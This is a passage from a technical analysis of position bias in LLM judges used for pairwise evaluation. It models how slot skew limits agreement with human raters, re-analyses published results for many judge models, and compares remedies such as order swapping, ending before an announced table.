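The fluency prompt that ZEPO started from had a 92/8 split, which puts the ceiling on agreement at about 58%. No judge could agree well with people under that prompt, however good it was at recognizing fluent writing. Milder skew allows much higher agreement. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, skew ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Taken at face value, those figures imply ceilings of 99.8% and 80.8%. Two people agree on about 81% of MT-Bench pairs when ties are excluded, so even the most skewed judge could in principle come close to that.

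At p = 0.5, the bounds are 0 and 1, so any rate of agreement is possible. A fair coin has no skew and agrees with people half the time. A judge that always chose the text people rejected would also have no skew, but it would never agree with them.

### A judge that sometimes ignores the texts

The ceiling is the highest agreement a skewed judge could reach, but estimating the actual loss requires an assumption about how the judge leans. One simple assumption is that the judge answers A on a share β of pairs, regardless of the texts. On the rest, it agrees with people with probability a, whichever slot holds the text they prefer.

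The judge then chooses A on all of the ignored pairs and on half of the others, so

p = β + (1 − β)/2 = (1 + β)/2

It is right on half of the ignored pairs by luck, and on a share a of the others:

agreement = β/2 + (1 − β)a = a − β(a − 0.5)

With β = 0.4, the decision rate is 0.7. If a = 0.8, removing the lean would raise agreement from 0.68 to 0.80. If a = 0.55, it would raise agreement only from 0.53 to 0.55. Removing the lean helps a judge that can tell the texts apart much more than one that can't.

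Since β is twice the skew, agreement in this model falls linearly as p moves away from an even split in either direction. A plot of agreement against p therefore has a sharp peak, unlike the rounded curve that Zhou and colleagues drew.

### A small push on every comparison

A judge might instead weigh the texts every time, with a constant push towards one slot. Let Q be the difference in quality between the text in slot A and the text in slot B, and suppose that people choose A whenever Q is above zero. The judge sees Q imperfectly, with an error E, and adds a lean b. It chooses A when

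Q + E + b > 0

Assume that Q and E are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same variance, σ².

A judge with no lean is wrong only when its error points in the opposite direction from the quality difference and is larger than that difference. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so the judge is wrong on a quarter of pairs and agreement is 0.75.

Now increase the lean towards A very slightly. The only verdicts that change are those where the judge was right on the edge, with Q + E = −b. Because Q and E have equal variance, each contributes half of that sum on average. Among these borderline pairs, Q therefore has a mean of −b/2 and a variance of σ²/2. The chance that A is nevertheless the better text is

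P(Q > 0) = Φ(−b / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The judge's decision rate is p = Φ(b / (σ√2)), so this chance is exactly 1 − p. At a decision rate of 0.6, for example, out of every 100 verdicts that switch from B to A, 40 become right and 60 become wrong.

As p rises, then, agreement changes at the rate (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Starting from 0.75 at an even split and adding up the changes gives

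agreement = 0.75 − (p − 0.5)²

This quadratic peaks at one half and has the same shape as the curve in the ZEPO paper. It is flat at the top because borderline verdicts are almost toss-ups near an even split, so a small shift in the split improves about as many verdicts as it worsens.

The height of the peak depends on the judge's *discrimination*, its ability to tell the better text from the worse. If the standard deviation of the errors is r times that of the quality differences, the peak is 1 − arctan(r)/π. The curve is exactly quadratic only when r = 1, but it peaks at an even split for other values too.

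| Size of the judge's errors | Agreement at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.7 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the spread in quality | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Equal to it | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Twice the spread | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

A good judge with a decision rate of 0.7 agrees with people more often than a perfectly balanced judge whose errors are twice as large as the differences it must detect. Comparing skew makes most sense when the judges discriminate about equally well, for example when comparing two prompts that differ mainly in the skew they cause.

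Human labels can also be wrong. If each human label matches the true sign of Q only 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the slots or the judge, the middle row's curve becomes 0.70 − 0.8(p − 0.5)². The peak stays at p = 0.5 but is lower, and the curve is shallower.

### How much could fixing the lean gain?

The same skew lowers agreement by quite different amounts under the two models. Suppose a judge would reach 75% agreement if balanced but has a skew of 0.192, the largest that Norman and colleagues found. Agreement falls by 9.6 percentage points if the judge ignores the texts on some pairs, and by 3.7 points if it has a constant push. With a skew of 0.02, the drops are 1 point and 0.04 points, respectively.

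The constant push is probably closer to how judges behave. It can change a verdict only when the rest of the evidence is fairly weak, so order should matter most when the texts are close in quality. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this pattern, citing Shi and colleagues. The judge in the simplest version of the other model is as likely to ignore a large difference as a small one.

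The log-odds model that Cai and colleagues use for judges also has a constant push toward one slot. If the push is 0.57 and the texts are equally good, moving a text from the unfavored slot to the favored one raises its chance of winning from 36% to 64%. If the judge scores that text 3 higher than the other, the same move raises the chance only from 92% to 97%.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard tool for separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from a tendency to give one answer. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) calls these *sensitivity* and *response bias*. Response bias depends on the *criterion*, the amount of evidence someone needs before answering "yes".

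For a pairwise judge, let H be how often it chooses A when people prefer A, and F how often it chooses A when people prefer B. Stanislaw and Todorov give the formulas

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z turns a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination. A judge with no lean has c = 0, and here a negative c means a lean towards A.

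When human preferences split evenly between the slots, the same two rates determine both skew and agreement:

p = (H + F) / 2

agreement = 1/2 + (H − F) / 2

The decision rate depends on the sum of H and F, while agreement depends on their difference. Measuring p without human labels therefore doesn't determine the difference, although the ceiling and floor limit it.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two imaginary people in a memory test who have the same d′ but different criteria. Here are their numbers recast as LLM judges, with a third, weaker judge added:

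| Judge | H | F | Decision rate | Agreement | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, balanced | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 84% | 2 | 0 |
| Good, leans towards A | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 74% | 2 | −1 |
| Weak, balanced | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.5 | 0 |

Moving the leaning judge's criterion back to zero would raise its agreement from 74% to 84%. The weak judge's criterion is already at zero, so this correction can't raise its agreement.

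Language models can show the same combination of better discrimination and a larger bias. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) measured both on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Mistral had a sensitivity of 1.97 and a criterion of −2.69, compared with 1.39 and −2.40 for Llama-3-Instruct. The paper concludes that Mistral needs its criterion adjusted rather than its capability improved. The less biased of two models therefore isn't necessarily better at discriminating, although this test did not involve pairwise judging.

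Signal detection theory also gives a reason to prefer the constant-push model. If a judge ignores the texts on a varying share of pairs, plotting H against F gives a straight line. The older "high threshold" model of perception also predicts a straight line, but experiments with people produce a bowed curve, according to an appendix from the National Academies. That is one reason psychologists rejected the threshold model. The same test would work on an LLM judge if the strength of its lean were varied.

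Rewording a prompt can change the criterion, the discrimination or both. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) compares a judge under two prompts, one stricter than the other. It states that its data do not establish that discrimination stayed the same, and that showing this would take an equivalence test. ZEPO's results have the same ambiguity because its search also changed the wording.

### Leans that cancel out

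A criterion can still matter when a judge chooses between two options, even though the judge only has to pick whichever text looks better. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the share of correct choices measures sensitivity alone only if the person doesn't favor one option in advance, but people often do favor one. *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) describes experiments where people's accuracy depended on whether the target came first or second.

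A lean can also change from one trial to the next. In *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015) asked people which of two identical tones was higher or louder. The listeners favored whichever answer the experimenters had marked correct on recent trials, rather than one answer throughout. Equal and opposite leans like these cancel out when averaged over all trials.

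Recent trials can't influence an LLM judge that handles each comparison separately, but its lean can still differ between questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports significant position bias on 24 of its 29 questions for both judges, even though GPT-4.1-mini's overall lean towards the first slot was not significant.

*BayesJudge* (2026) estimates the lean of three judges on SummEval. It also counts the pairs where a judge chose the same slot in both orders:

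| Judge | Estimated lean | First slot both times | Second slot both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 27 | 273 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −2.35 | 1 | 794 |

A negative number means a lean towards the second slot. A constant push towards one slot describes Claude-Haiku-4.5 very well, since all but one of its 795 slot-driven pairs went the same way. It describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash less well, because most of that judge's 106 slot-driven pairs cancel out, leaving a net lean of only 30 pairs towards the second slot.

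GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot here but the first in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. The direction of the skew evidently depends on the task or prompt as well as the model, so a skew measured in one setting may be useless in another.

In the constant-push model, a lean that varies randomly around zero acts like extra error. If it varies as much as the judge's existing errors do, peak agreement falls from 0.75 to about 0.70 while the decision rate stays at 0.5. Running each pair in both orders can expose such leans. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* does this and counts how often the same text wins both times and how often the same slot does. Like the flip rate, its slot count includes leans in both directions.

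### What random order hides

In the ten-pair example, the judge's preference for longer text did not show in the decision rate. Even a judge that always chose the longer text would have a rate of about 0.5 if the texts were in random order.

The same is true of any judge whose verdict depends only on the texts, whether it prefers bulleted lists, its own writing or factual mistakes. Collecting more comparisons only brings the measured rate closer to 0.5. In the constant-push model, such a preference is part of the error E. It can lower the peak but doesn't move the judge away from an even split.

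*AlpacaEval*, an automated test of chatbots, includes a real version of this judge, called "longest", among the evaluators it compares with people. It randomizes the order of the answers, so the first answer should win half the time, according to its documentation. "Longest" would therefore get the top score in a search that rewarded only balance.

### When half is the wrong target

An even split is also the wrong target for verdicts with fixed meanings, as in the video experiment. Suppose people accept 80 out of 100 answers. A judge forced to accept exactly 50 must reject at least 30 that people accept, so it can agree with them on at most 70% of the answers. A judge that accepted everything would agree with them on 80%.

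If people choose an option at rate h, the general ceiling is

agreement ≤ 1 − |p − h|

A judge's rate of choosing a slot should therefore be compared with the human rate, h. In a pairwise comparison, randomizing the answer order makes h about one half for each slot. The standard RewardBench loader always puts the better answer in slot A, so h for that slot is 1, and a balanced judge, which chooses each slot equally often, could agree with at most half of the labels.

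Even matching the human acceptance rate doesn't necessarily maximize agreement. Jones and colleagues note that the best criterion maximizes some payoff, such as the percentage correct, and their formula for that criterion includes how often each case occurs. If errors are normally distributed, d′ is 1 and humans accept 80% of answers, agreement would be about 62% for a judge that accepted half of the answers and 78% for one that accepted 80%. The maximum is 81%, which requires accepting about 94%. Since a judge this weak can maximize agreement by accepting nearly every answer, there is good reason to report more than raw agreement.

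Agreement can be reported separately for each human label, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does for Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, an early open chatbot. It measures how often a judge agrees with people when they prefer Alpaca's answer, and how often it agrees when they prefer the opponent's. Suppose those rates are 60% and 90%. Overall agreement would be 84% if people preferred Alpaca on a fifth of pairs and 75% if they preferred it on half, even though the judge's two rates stayed the same.

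### Pairs and rankings

These results all concern agreement on individual pairs, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between rankings. A constant lean can lower pair agreement without changing the final ranking. In the model used by Cai and colleagues, the better-scoring text still wins more than half the time, averaged over both orders.

A lean toward one slot makes each comparison less informative. Suppose one text's score is 1 higher than the other's. Without a lean, it wins 73% of the time. With a lean of 2.35 in either direction, it wins 97% of the time in the favored slot and 21% in the other, for an average of 59%. The ranking can still come out right, but it takes more comparisons. PairS, the sorting method behind ZEPO's results, uses only some of the possible comparisons, so slot leans may not cancel out and can make the ranking itself less accurate.

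Pair agreement and rank correlation can put judges in opposite orders. In *AlpacaEval*'s tests, the "longest" judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 62.2% of pairs, compared with 57.3% for a judge based on ChatGPT. But when the same judges ranked whole chatbots, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.27 for "longest" and 0.72 for ChatGPT. There were only nine chatbots, so both correlations are imprecise. The formula 0.75 − (p − 0.5)² shows why a hump is plausible, but it can't predict the height or steepness of the one that Zhou and colleagues found.

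## Do less skewed judges agree more with people?

The hump-shaped curve in the 2024 study shows results for different wordings of a prompt given to the same model. Developers more often have to choose between models, which differ in many ways besides skew. A model with little skew may be better overall, or it may still be poor at telling good answers from bad.

Norman and colleagues collected the most useful data on this question. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, producing about 541,000 judgments. Every judge got the same pairwise template at temperature 0, which makes output nearly deterministic. For models that normally reason before answering, they mostly turned the reasoning off or limited it, so the results may not describe these models as people usually run them.

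They measured kappa on all three benchmarks but skew only on MT-Bench, by showing each pair in both orders. They do not report how skew and kappa relate across judges, so the correlations below are new calculations from their published figures.

### Twenty-one judges, three benchmarks

The Spearman correlation here compares two rankings of the judges, one from least to most skewed and the other from highest to lowest kappa, with tied judges sharing the average rank. On MT-Bench, the squared differences between the two ranks add up to 1,307, so the correlation between the rankings is 1 − 6 × 1,307 / (21 × 440) = 0.15. Low skew therefore goes with high kappa, but only weakly. The correlation between skew and kappa themselves is −0.15.

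| Benchmark | What the labels record | Skew and kappa, 21 judges | One average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human preference | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness | −0.61 | −0.78 |
| RewardBench | A mix of correctness and taste | −0.50 | −0.78 |

The less skewed judges were clearly better at finding correct answers, but barely better on the only one of the three benchmarks that consists of human preference votes. With 21 judges, a correlation needs an absolute value of about 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level.

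The MT-Bench correlation is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.55 to 0.30, so a moderate relationship could still exist. But the difference between the MT-Bench and JudgeBench correlations is probably real. A standard test for two correlations that share a variable gives a p-value of about 0.03.

That test treats the judges as independent, but 14 of the 21 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Models from one company share training data and methods, so a single quirk can appear in several of them and be counted as separate evidence each time. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) had the same problem with 25 judges from six providers, and two of its four claims no longer held when the judges were grouped by company. The last column of the table shows a cruder version of this grouping, with each company's models averaged into one point. With only ten points, a correlation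 has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, but the contrast between preference and correctness gets sharper.

The order of the answers in a benchmark can also create a false relationship between skew and agreement. In the first version of JudgeSense, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew, the correct candidate came first in every pairwise item. A judge that always answers A has the largest possible skew, 0.5, but on that benchmark it would score the same as a perfect judge, and any balanced judge would score lower. RewardBench's standard loader has the same flaw, which Norman and colleagues avoided by shuffling the positions.

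### Why is the link so weak on MT-Bench?

Some judges go strongly against the expected pattern. GPT-5.4-mini is among the least skewed judges but has the lowest MT-Bench kappa of all 21. DeepSeek V3.2 has the third-largest skew but the third-highest kappa.

| Judge | Skew | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.958 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
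| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.889 | 0.376 | 0.372 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.888 | 0.430 | 0.715 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.916 | 0.486 | 0.545 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.988 | 0.437 | 0.578 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.992 | 0.406 | 0.289 |

Those two judges don't account for all of the correlation on MT-Bench, though. Without them it is −0.36, but with 19 judges it would need to reach about −0.46 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

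A more likely reason is that most of these judges are not skewed enough for it to matter much. Their median skew is 0.045. If a judge has a constant push towards one slot, the quadratic curve implies that a skew of this size lowers agreement by about 0.2 percentage points, and even DeepSeek's 0.094 lowers it by only about 0.9 points. Raw agreement on MT-Bench ranges from 78.8% to 85.1%, so other differences between the models easily hide such a small effect.

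The judges in the 2024 study were much more skewed, with skews of 0.3 or 0.4 for some of its original prompts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models, including Llama-3 8B, one of the two in the 2024 study, on 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Llama-3's verdicts were inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs, compared with 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A relationship between skew and agreement with people that is obvious among judges like Llama-3 could be too small to see among judges that change their verdict on 4% to 19% of pairs when the order is swapped.

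The narrow range of MT-Bench scores must also weaken the correlation. Kappa ranges from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Adjacent judges in the MT-Bench ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average, so small errors can reorder them.

### What the MT-Bench kappas measure

Ties probably cause some of this compression. The kappas seem to include ties while the raw agreement figures leave them out, so ties could explain much of the gap between the two. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance.

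A modest number of human ties could lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 to roughly its reported kappa of 0.511. If people called a tie on 15% of pairs and Gemini never did, Gemini would match people on 84.9% of the remaining pairs, or about 72% of all pairs. Chance agreement would be about 0.43, giving a kappa of about 0.52. Under the same assumptions, even a judge that matched people on every pair where they had a preference would have a kappa of only about 0.74.

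The paper also gets the effect of balance backwards when it explains why the gap is largest on MT-Bench. It states that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but for a given number of labels, chance agreement is lowest when the labels are evenly distributed, provided both raters use them at the same rates. Chance agreement is one third with three balanced labels and one half with two, and it can reach 100% when all the labels are the same.

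Ties could distort the correlation with skew too. If the published skew includes ties in its denominator, a judge that often declares a tie will look more skewed than it is. The same judge can also match more of the human ties, which raises its kappa. Together these effects could hide a real tendency for balanced judges to agree better with people. Raw agreement offers a rough check because it leaves out pairs that people called a tie. Its correlation with skew is −0.30, stronger than the −0.15 for kappa but still not significant. If raw agreement counts the judge's own ties as misses, −0.30 would exaggerate the relationship, and the true correlation may be between the two values.

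### Flip rate tracks agreement much better

Norman and colleagues also report flip rates on MT-Bench and JudgeBench for 17 of the judges. Flip rate correlates with kappa at −0.83 on MT-Bench and −0.89 on JudgeBench. For the same judges, skew measured on MT-Bench correlates with kappa at only −0.11 on MT-Bench and −0.66 on JudgeBench. A narrow range of kappas cannot be the main reason for skew's weak correlation on MT-Bench, because flip rate correlates strongly with the same kappas.

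Flips in opposite directions cancel out when skew is calculated, and some of these judges evidently flip both ways. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs, nearly as often as Qwen 3 8B, but its skew was only 0.020. GPT-5.4-mini also looks much less unusual by flip rate than by skew, since it has the third-highest flip rate and the lowest kappa. DeepSeek flipped less often than most.

Flip rate has an advantage in this comparison, however, because it comes from the same benchmark as the kappa it is used to predict. Flipping also lowers agreement directly, because when people prefer one text, a judge that switches its choice with the order can match them in only one of the two orders. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B flipped on 36.7% of pairs, which would account for about 18 of its 35 percentage points of error if it declared no ties. Removing the order effect would not necessarily recover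 those 18 points, because the judge may have been unable to tell which answer was correct on many of the flipped pairs.

Random variation also contributes to the flips. MiniMax and GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges, meaning they were the least likely to repeat a verdict when given the same pair again in the same order, so some of their flips would probably have happened without a swap.

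The published skews also seem inconsistent with the flip rates. Without ties, a judge's skew cannot be more than half its flip rate, but nine of the 17 judges exceed that limit. The simplest explanation may be that the published figure is the difference between A's share and B's share, which is twice the skew. If so, only four judges exceed the limit, by at most 0.006, and the use of separate runs could explain this. Halving every skew would not change the rankings or the correlations, but it would make the expected loss of agreement even smaller.

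### Repeating a verdict is not the same as being right

Two of the most skewed judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the highest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, at 0.992 and 0.988. A judge that always picked the first slot would be perfectly repeatable, so running a judge several times with the answers in the same order cannot reveal its skew. Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox" and recommend checking for skew whenever test-retest reliability is above 0.95.

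The paradox is a useful warning, but it is based on only two judges. Across all 17, the correlation between test-retest reliability and skew is 0.26, which is far from significant. The correlation between test-retest reliability and kappa on MT-Bench is 0.02, so knowing how consistently a judge repeated its verdicts was almost no help in predicting how well it agreed with people.

### General capability as a common cause

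Differences in model capability could explain the correlations on JudgeBench and RewardBench, even if skew has little effect on scores on either benchmark. A more capable model is better at working out which answer is correct, and its verdicts may depend less on the order of the answers because it distinguishes between them more clearly. Norman and colleagues placed ten of their judges in a tier of recent frontier and open models. The median skew in that tier was about 0.03, compared with 0.05 for the other 11 judges.

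Some judges with nearly the same skew differ widely in accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a skew of 0.038 and a raw agreement of 96% with the labels on JudgeBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 has 0.041 and 83%, and GPT-4o has 0.045 and 67%. The skews come from MT-Bench and could be larger on harder questions, since the median flip rate rose from about 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench. Even so, a difference of 0.007 in skew is unlikely to explain a gap of about 30 percentage points in agreement.

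A partial correlation estimates how two measures would be related among judges with the same value on a third, so it can show roughly what skew adds beyond capability. With JudgeBench kappa as the proxy for capability, the correlation between skew and RewardBench kappa changes from −0.50 to 0.12, so skew adds nothing. With RewardBench kappa as the proxy, the correlation between skew and JudgeBench kappa shrinks only to −0.42, just short of significance, so some of that relationship may be separate from general capability.

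For human preference, by contrast, more skewed judges show slightly higher agreement. Among judges with similar JudgeBench kappas, the correlation between skew and MT-Bench kappa is 0.23. This correlation is not significant, and there is no good reason to think that skew helps. But these data provide no evidence that, of two equally capable models, the less skewed one will agree better with people.

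The 21 judges include three full-size OpenAI models and a mini version of each. In each pair, the full-size model had the higher kappa on MT-Bench. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were almost exactly as skewed as their mini versions. GPT-5.4 was more skewed than its mini version (0.083 versus 0.013), but it was the better judge on all three benchmarks.

### Does size reduce order effects?

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. Across the eight judges, those with lower flip rates tended to be more accurate on LLMBar, the instruction-following benchmark (correlation −0.957). The smallest Qwen3 flipped on 32% of pairs, and the MiniMax models on 12% to 15%.

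That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from eight related models on a single benchmark. The MiniMax releases did not differ reliably in accuracy, so most of the pattern probably comes from the gap between the two families and from the weakest Qwen3 models. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant gains between successive models were from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 4B, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena.

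Order effects also explain only part of the smallest model's poor accuracy of 46.3%. If it was right on half of the pairs where its choice changed with the order, it was right on only about 45% of the pairs where it chose the same output both times. The model seems to have chosen many of LLMBar's attractive but wrong outputs regardless of order.

Model size made less difference to agreement with human preferences. Going from 1.7B to 32B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 68%, but only from 63% to 69% on Chatbot Arena, and accuracy on PandaLM fell from 78% to 77%. Yang and colleagues did not measure flips on Chatbot Arena or PandaLM, so we don't know whether the larger models became less sensitive to order there without agreeing better with people. The pattern resembles the one among the 21 judges, where capability affected correctness much more than agreement with human preferences.

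### Skew may not carry over from one task to another

Comparing models by skew makes most sense if skew is a fairly stable trait of a model. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured order effects for 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. It does not report how well each judge agreed with people, but its data can show whether a judge that is balanced on one benchmark is also balanced on the other.

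They also use the term "preference fairness", for a score that runs from −1 (always the first slot) to 1 (always the second). The formula looks complicated but simplifies a great deal. Let r be the number of pairs where the judge flips towards the second slot and q the number where it flips towards the first. The raw score is

r × r/(r + q) − q × q/(r + q) = r − q

Dividing this by the number of pairs, its largest possible size, gives a score. When there are only two options, the score's absolute value is exactly twice the skew. DevBench also allowed ties, so the relationship is less exact there.

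Gemini 1.5 Flash gave no usable answer in 96% of cases on DevBench. Across the other 14 judges, the size of the skew score on MT-Bench had a correlation of −0.03 with its size on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0.01 on MT-Bench to 0.22 on DevBench, while Gemini 1.0 Pro went from 0.30 to −0.05. The share of pairs on which a judge kept its verdict after a swap was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.63 between the two benchmarks. These models are old, and the different treatment of ties may account for some of the instability. Still, a judge's skew on one task seems to be a poor predictor of its skew on another, while its tendency to change its verdict after a swap is reasonably consistent.

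Shi and colleagues conclude that order effects depend strongly on the quality gap between the answers. That is plausible, but the way they measure the gap makes the relationship look stronger than it is. They calculate it from the judge's own verdicts and count a pair as a tie whenever the verdict flips after the answers are swapped. If a judge flipped on every pair, the measured gap would be zero even if one set of answers was far better. Measuring the gap with human ratings would be a better test.

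### Direct evidence on human preference

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared three judges' choices with human choices on 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers. The study took the pairs from three preference datasets, removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, and randomized the order of the answers in each pair.

| Judge | Chose slot B | Skew | Agreed with people |
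|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.1% | 0.021 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1% | 0.031 | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 0.112 | 68.0% |

The less skewed a judge was, the more it agreed with people. Three judges would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so the ordering is weak evidence. The gap of 2.5 percentage points between Gemini and Claude is too large to be sampling error with this many pairs, and it is about the size that skew could produce. If the two judges could tell the texts apart equally well, a constant push towards one slot would produce a gap of about 1 point. If Claude instead ignored the texts on some pairs, the gap would be about 4 points.

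But Claude also differed from people in ways unrelated to order. It was less likely than they were to prefer an answer that met a potentially sensitive request over one that refused it. This could account for some of the 2.5 points, and the study does not separate it from the effect of order.

The three judges agreed with one another on about 82% of pairs, much more often than they agreed with people. They evidently share preferences that people don't, and skew can't explain most of that. Agreement with people also varied far more across datasets for GPT-5.1 than it did across judges. On Reddit questions about academia and the law, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' preferences only about 30% of the time, which is worse than chance.

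*BayesJudge* found very different leans in three judges on SummEval, but it does not report how often each judge agreed with people. It does show that agreement would depend on which people the judge is compared with. Its method used only GPT-4o-mini's verdicts from both orders and accounted for that judge's lean towards the second slot. It correctly predicted 59.5% of the experts' labels and 39.2% of the crowdworkers', where each label was A, B or a tie.

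## Does removing order effects raise agreement?

Comparing models cannot show whether skew itself lowers agreement, because a less skewed model may also be a better judge overall. A cleaner test is to remove one judge's order effect and check whether it then agrees more with people. The gains in such tests are mostly small, and the most common remedy can raise or lower measured agreement for reasons largely unrelated to bias.

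### Four remedies

Suppose that, in the log-odds model described earlier, a judge's order bias adds a constant 1 to the log-odds of choosing the text in slot A. X's lead is how much higher the judge scores text X than text Y. The table shows the probability that the judge chooses X in each order, and the verdict under each of three remedies.

| X's lead | P(X), X in slot A | P(X), X in slot B | Average both orders | Tie on disagreement | Shift the threshold |
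|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | X | X | X |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.38 | X | Tie | X |
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 | Y | Tie | Y |

Averaging the probabilities from both orders beat ZEPO on Newsroom. In the second row, the mean probability for X is 0.60, so X wins. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes two ways to combine the orders when the judge gives scores instead of a preference. One combines the two orders' score distributions and then summarizes the result, while the other summarizes each order's distribution first and then combines the summaries.

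The tie rule that Zheng and colleagues used also needs both orders, but it uses only whether the two verdicts agree. It therefore works with any judge, including one that reveals no probabilities, but ignores how strong each preference was. If the push toward one slot is constant, the rule returns a tie whenever the gap between the two scores is smaller than the push. In *BayesJudge*, Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the same slot twice on 795 SummEval pairs, all of which the rule would count as ties. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges for edited images, notes that the standard rule "filters rather than resolves" the instability, and describes a more lenient version that keeps the winner from one order if the other order gave a tie.

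After setup, shifting the threshold takes only one call per comparison. The researcher runs the judge on unlabelled pairs, each in random order, finds the log-odds value that splits the verdicts evenly (here 1), and then counts only values above it as a choice of A. This corrects a constant bias toward one position, but not a bias that changes from question to question. *CalibraEval* (2024) also recalibrates a judge's output probabilities to reduce selection bias, and reports less of it and higher accuracy on average.

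The fourth remedy is to train the judge itself until order matters less.

### The first large gains came mostly from other changes

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to compare its own answers with Vicuna-13B's on 80 questions. Vicuna won 2.5% of the time when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, even though the prompt told ChatGPT not to let the order affect its judgment.

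Three of the researchers labelled the 80 pairs as a win, tie or loss, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. The full method raised GPT-4's agreement with that vote from 52.7% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 58.7%. The labellers matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average, even though each one's vote counted towards it.

But the method changed several things at once. The original prompt asked for scores first and an explanation afterwards. The new one asked for the explanation first, and the researchers averaged several samples as well as both orders. Their results include a comparison that isolates the order:

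| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation first, one sample | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, six samples, one order | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |

With the number of samples held at six, balancing the order of the answers raised agreement with human raters by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT. On 80 questions, that is between one and three more correct verdicts. Most of the total improvement came from having the judges explain before giving a verdict and from sampling them more often.

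Those changes also made the judge less sensitive to order. When ChatGPT explained its reasoning before scoring and was sampled three times, swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 35.0% of pairs, down from 82.5%. A judge that has worked through both answers before scoring them may have less reason to rely on their order.

Wang and colleagues also used unstable verdicts to decide which pairs to send to people. Sending the fifth of pairs with the least stable verdicts raised GPT-4's agreement with human raters from 62.5% to 73.8%. The human labels for those pairs seem to be the same ones that defined the correct answers, which would guarantee agreement on them. Sending a random fifth would therefore have added about 7.5 points. The least stable fifth added 11.3, so the judge evidently made more mistakes on pairs where its verdict was unstable.

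### Swapping helped on one benchmark and hurt on another

Soumik (2026) makes the broadest comparison of remedies in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its main title with Shi and colleagues' study of order effects. Soumik tests nine strategies on five judges, using 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. The strategies include a plain prompt, order swapping with the tie rule, a five-part scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, panels of several verdicts, and combinations of these.

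The table compares the plain prompt with order swapping. Human raters called a tie on 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs, while every LLMBar pair has a better answer.

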